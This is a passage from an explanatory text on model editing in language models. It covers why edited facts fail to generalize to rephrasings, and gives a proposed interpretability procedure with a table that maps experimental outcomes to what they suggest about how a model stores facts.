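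Models also acquire edited facts differently from ordinary ones. A model usually learns that the Space Needle is in Seattle from many sentences, whereas most editing methods write the new location with a single wording. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned a fact from one kind of sentence often could not recall it when given other prompts. An edited fact may fail to carry over to rephrasings for the same reason, even if the model could recall the original fact from every wording.

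Ye and colleagues argue more generally that an edit specifies the answer to one prompt, and infinitely many models would give that answer while differing on all other prompts. The editing method and the model's existing weights determine which of these models results. Edit generalization therefore measures the method and the model together.

Researchers could still learn something about the original model from a failed rephrasing by looking inside the model. They could compute s(k), the share of the edit's change that the rephrasing receives, and then add the full change, v\* − Wk\*, to the edited block's output at the subject's name. If the new answer appears, the edit failed because the keys didn't match. If it doesn't, they could search for a value that produces the new answer for the rephrasing and test whether it also works for the original wording.

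| What happens | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| The edited wording fails too, or many unrelated answers change | The edit was too weak or damaged the model |
| The share is small, and delivering the full change produces the new answer | The keys didn't match, and a single stored fact could explain everything |
| The full change fails, but another value at the same place works for both wordings | The researchers tuned the first value too closely to one wording |
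| A value exists for each wording, but none works for both | Later layers read the subject's information differently for the two wordings |
| No value at that place changes the answer to the rephrasing | The rephrasing gets its answer from somewhere else |

Only the last two results would count against a fully shared mechanism. Even the last wouldn't prove that there is a separate store, because the answer might come from attention heads that serve both wordings, or from other words in the prompt. To find out, researchers would have to locate that other source in the unedited model, switch it off, and check whether the original wording still produces the answer.
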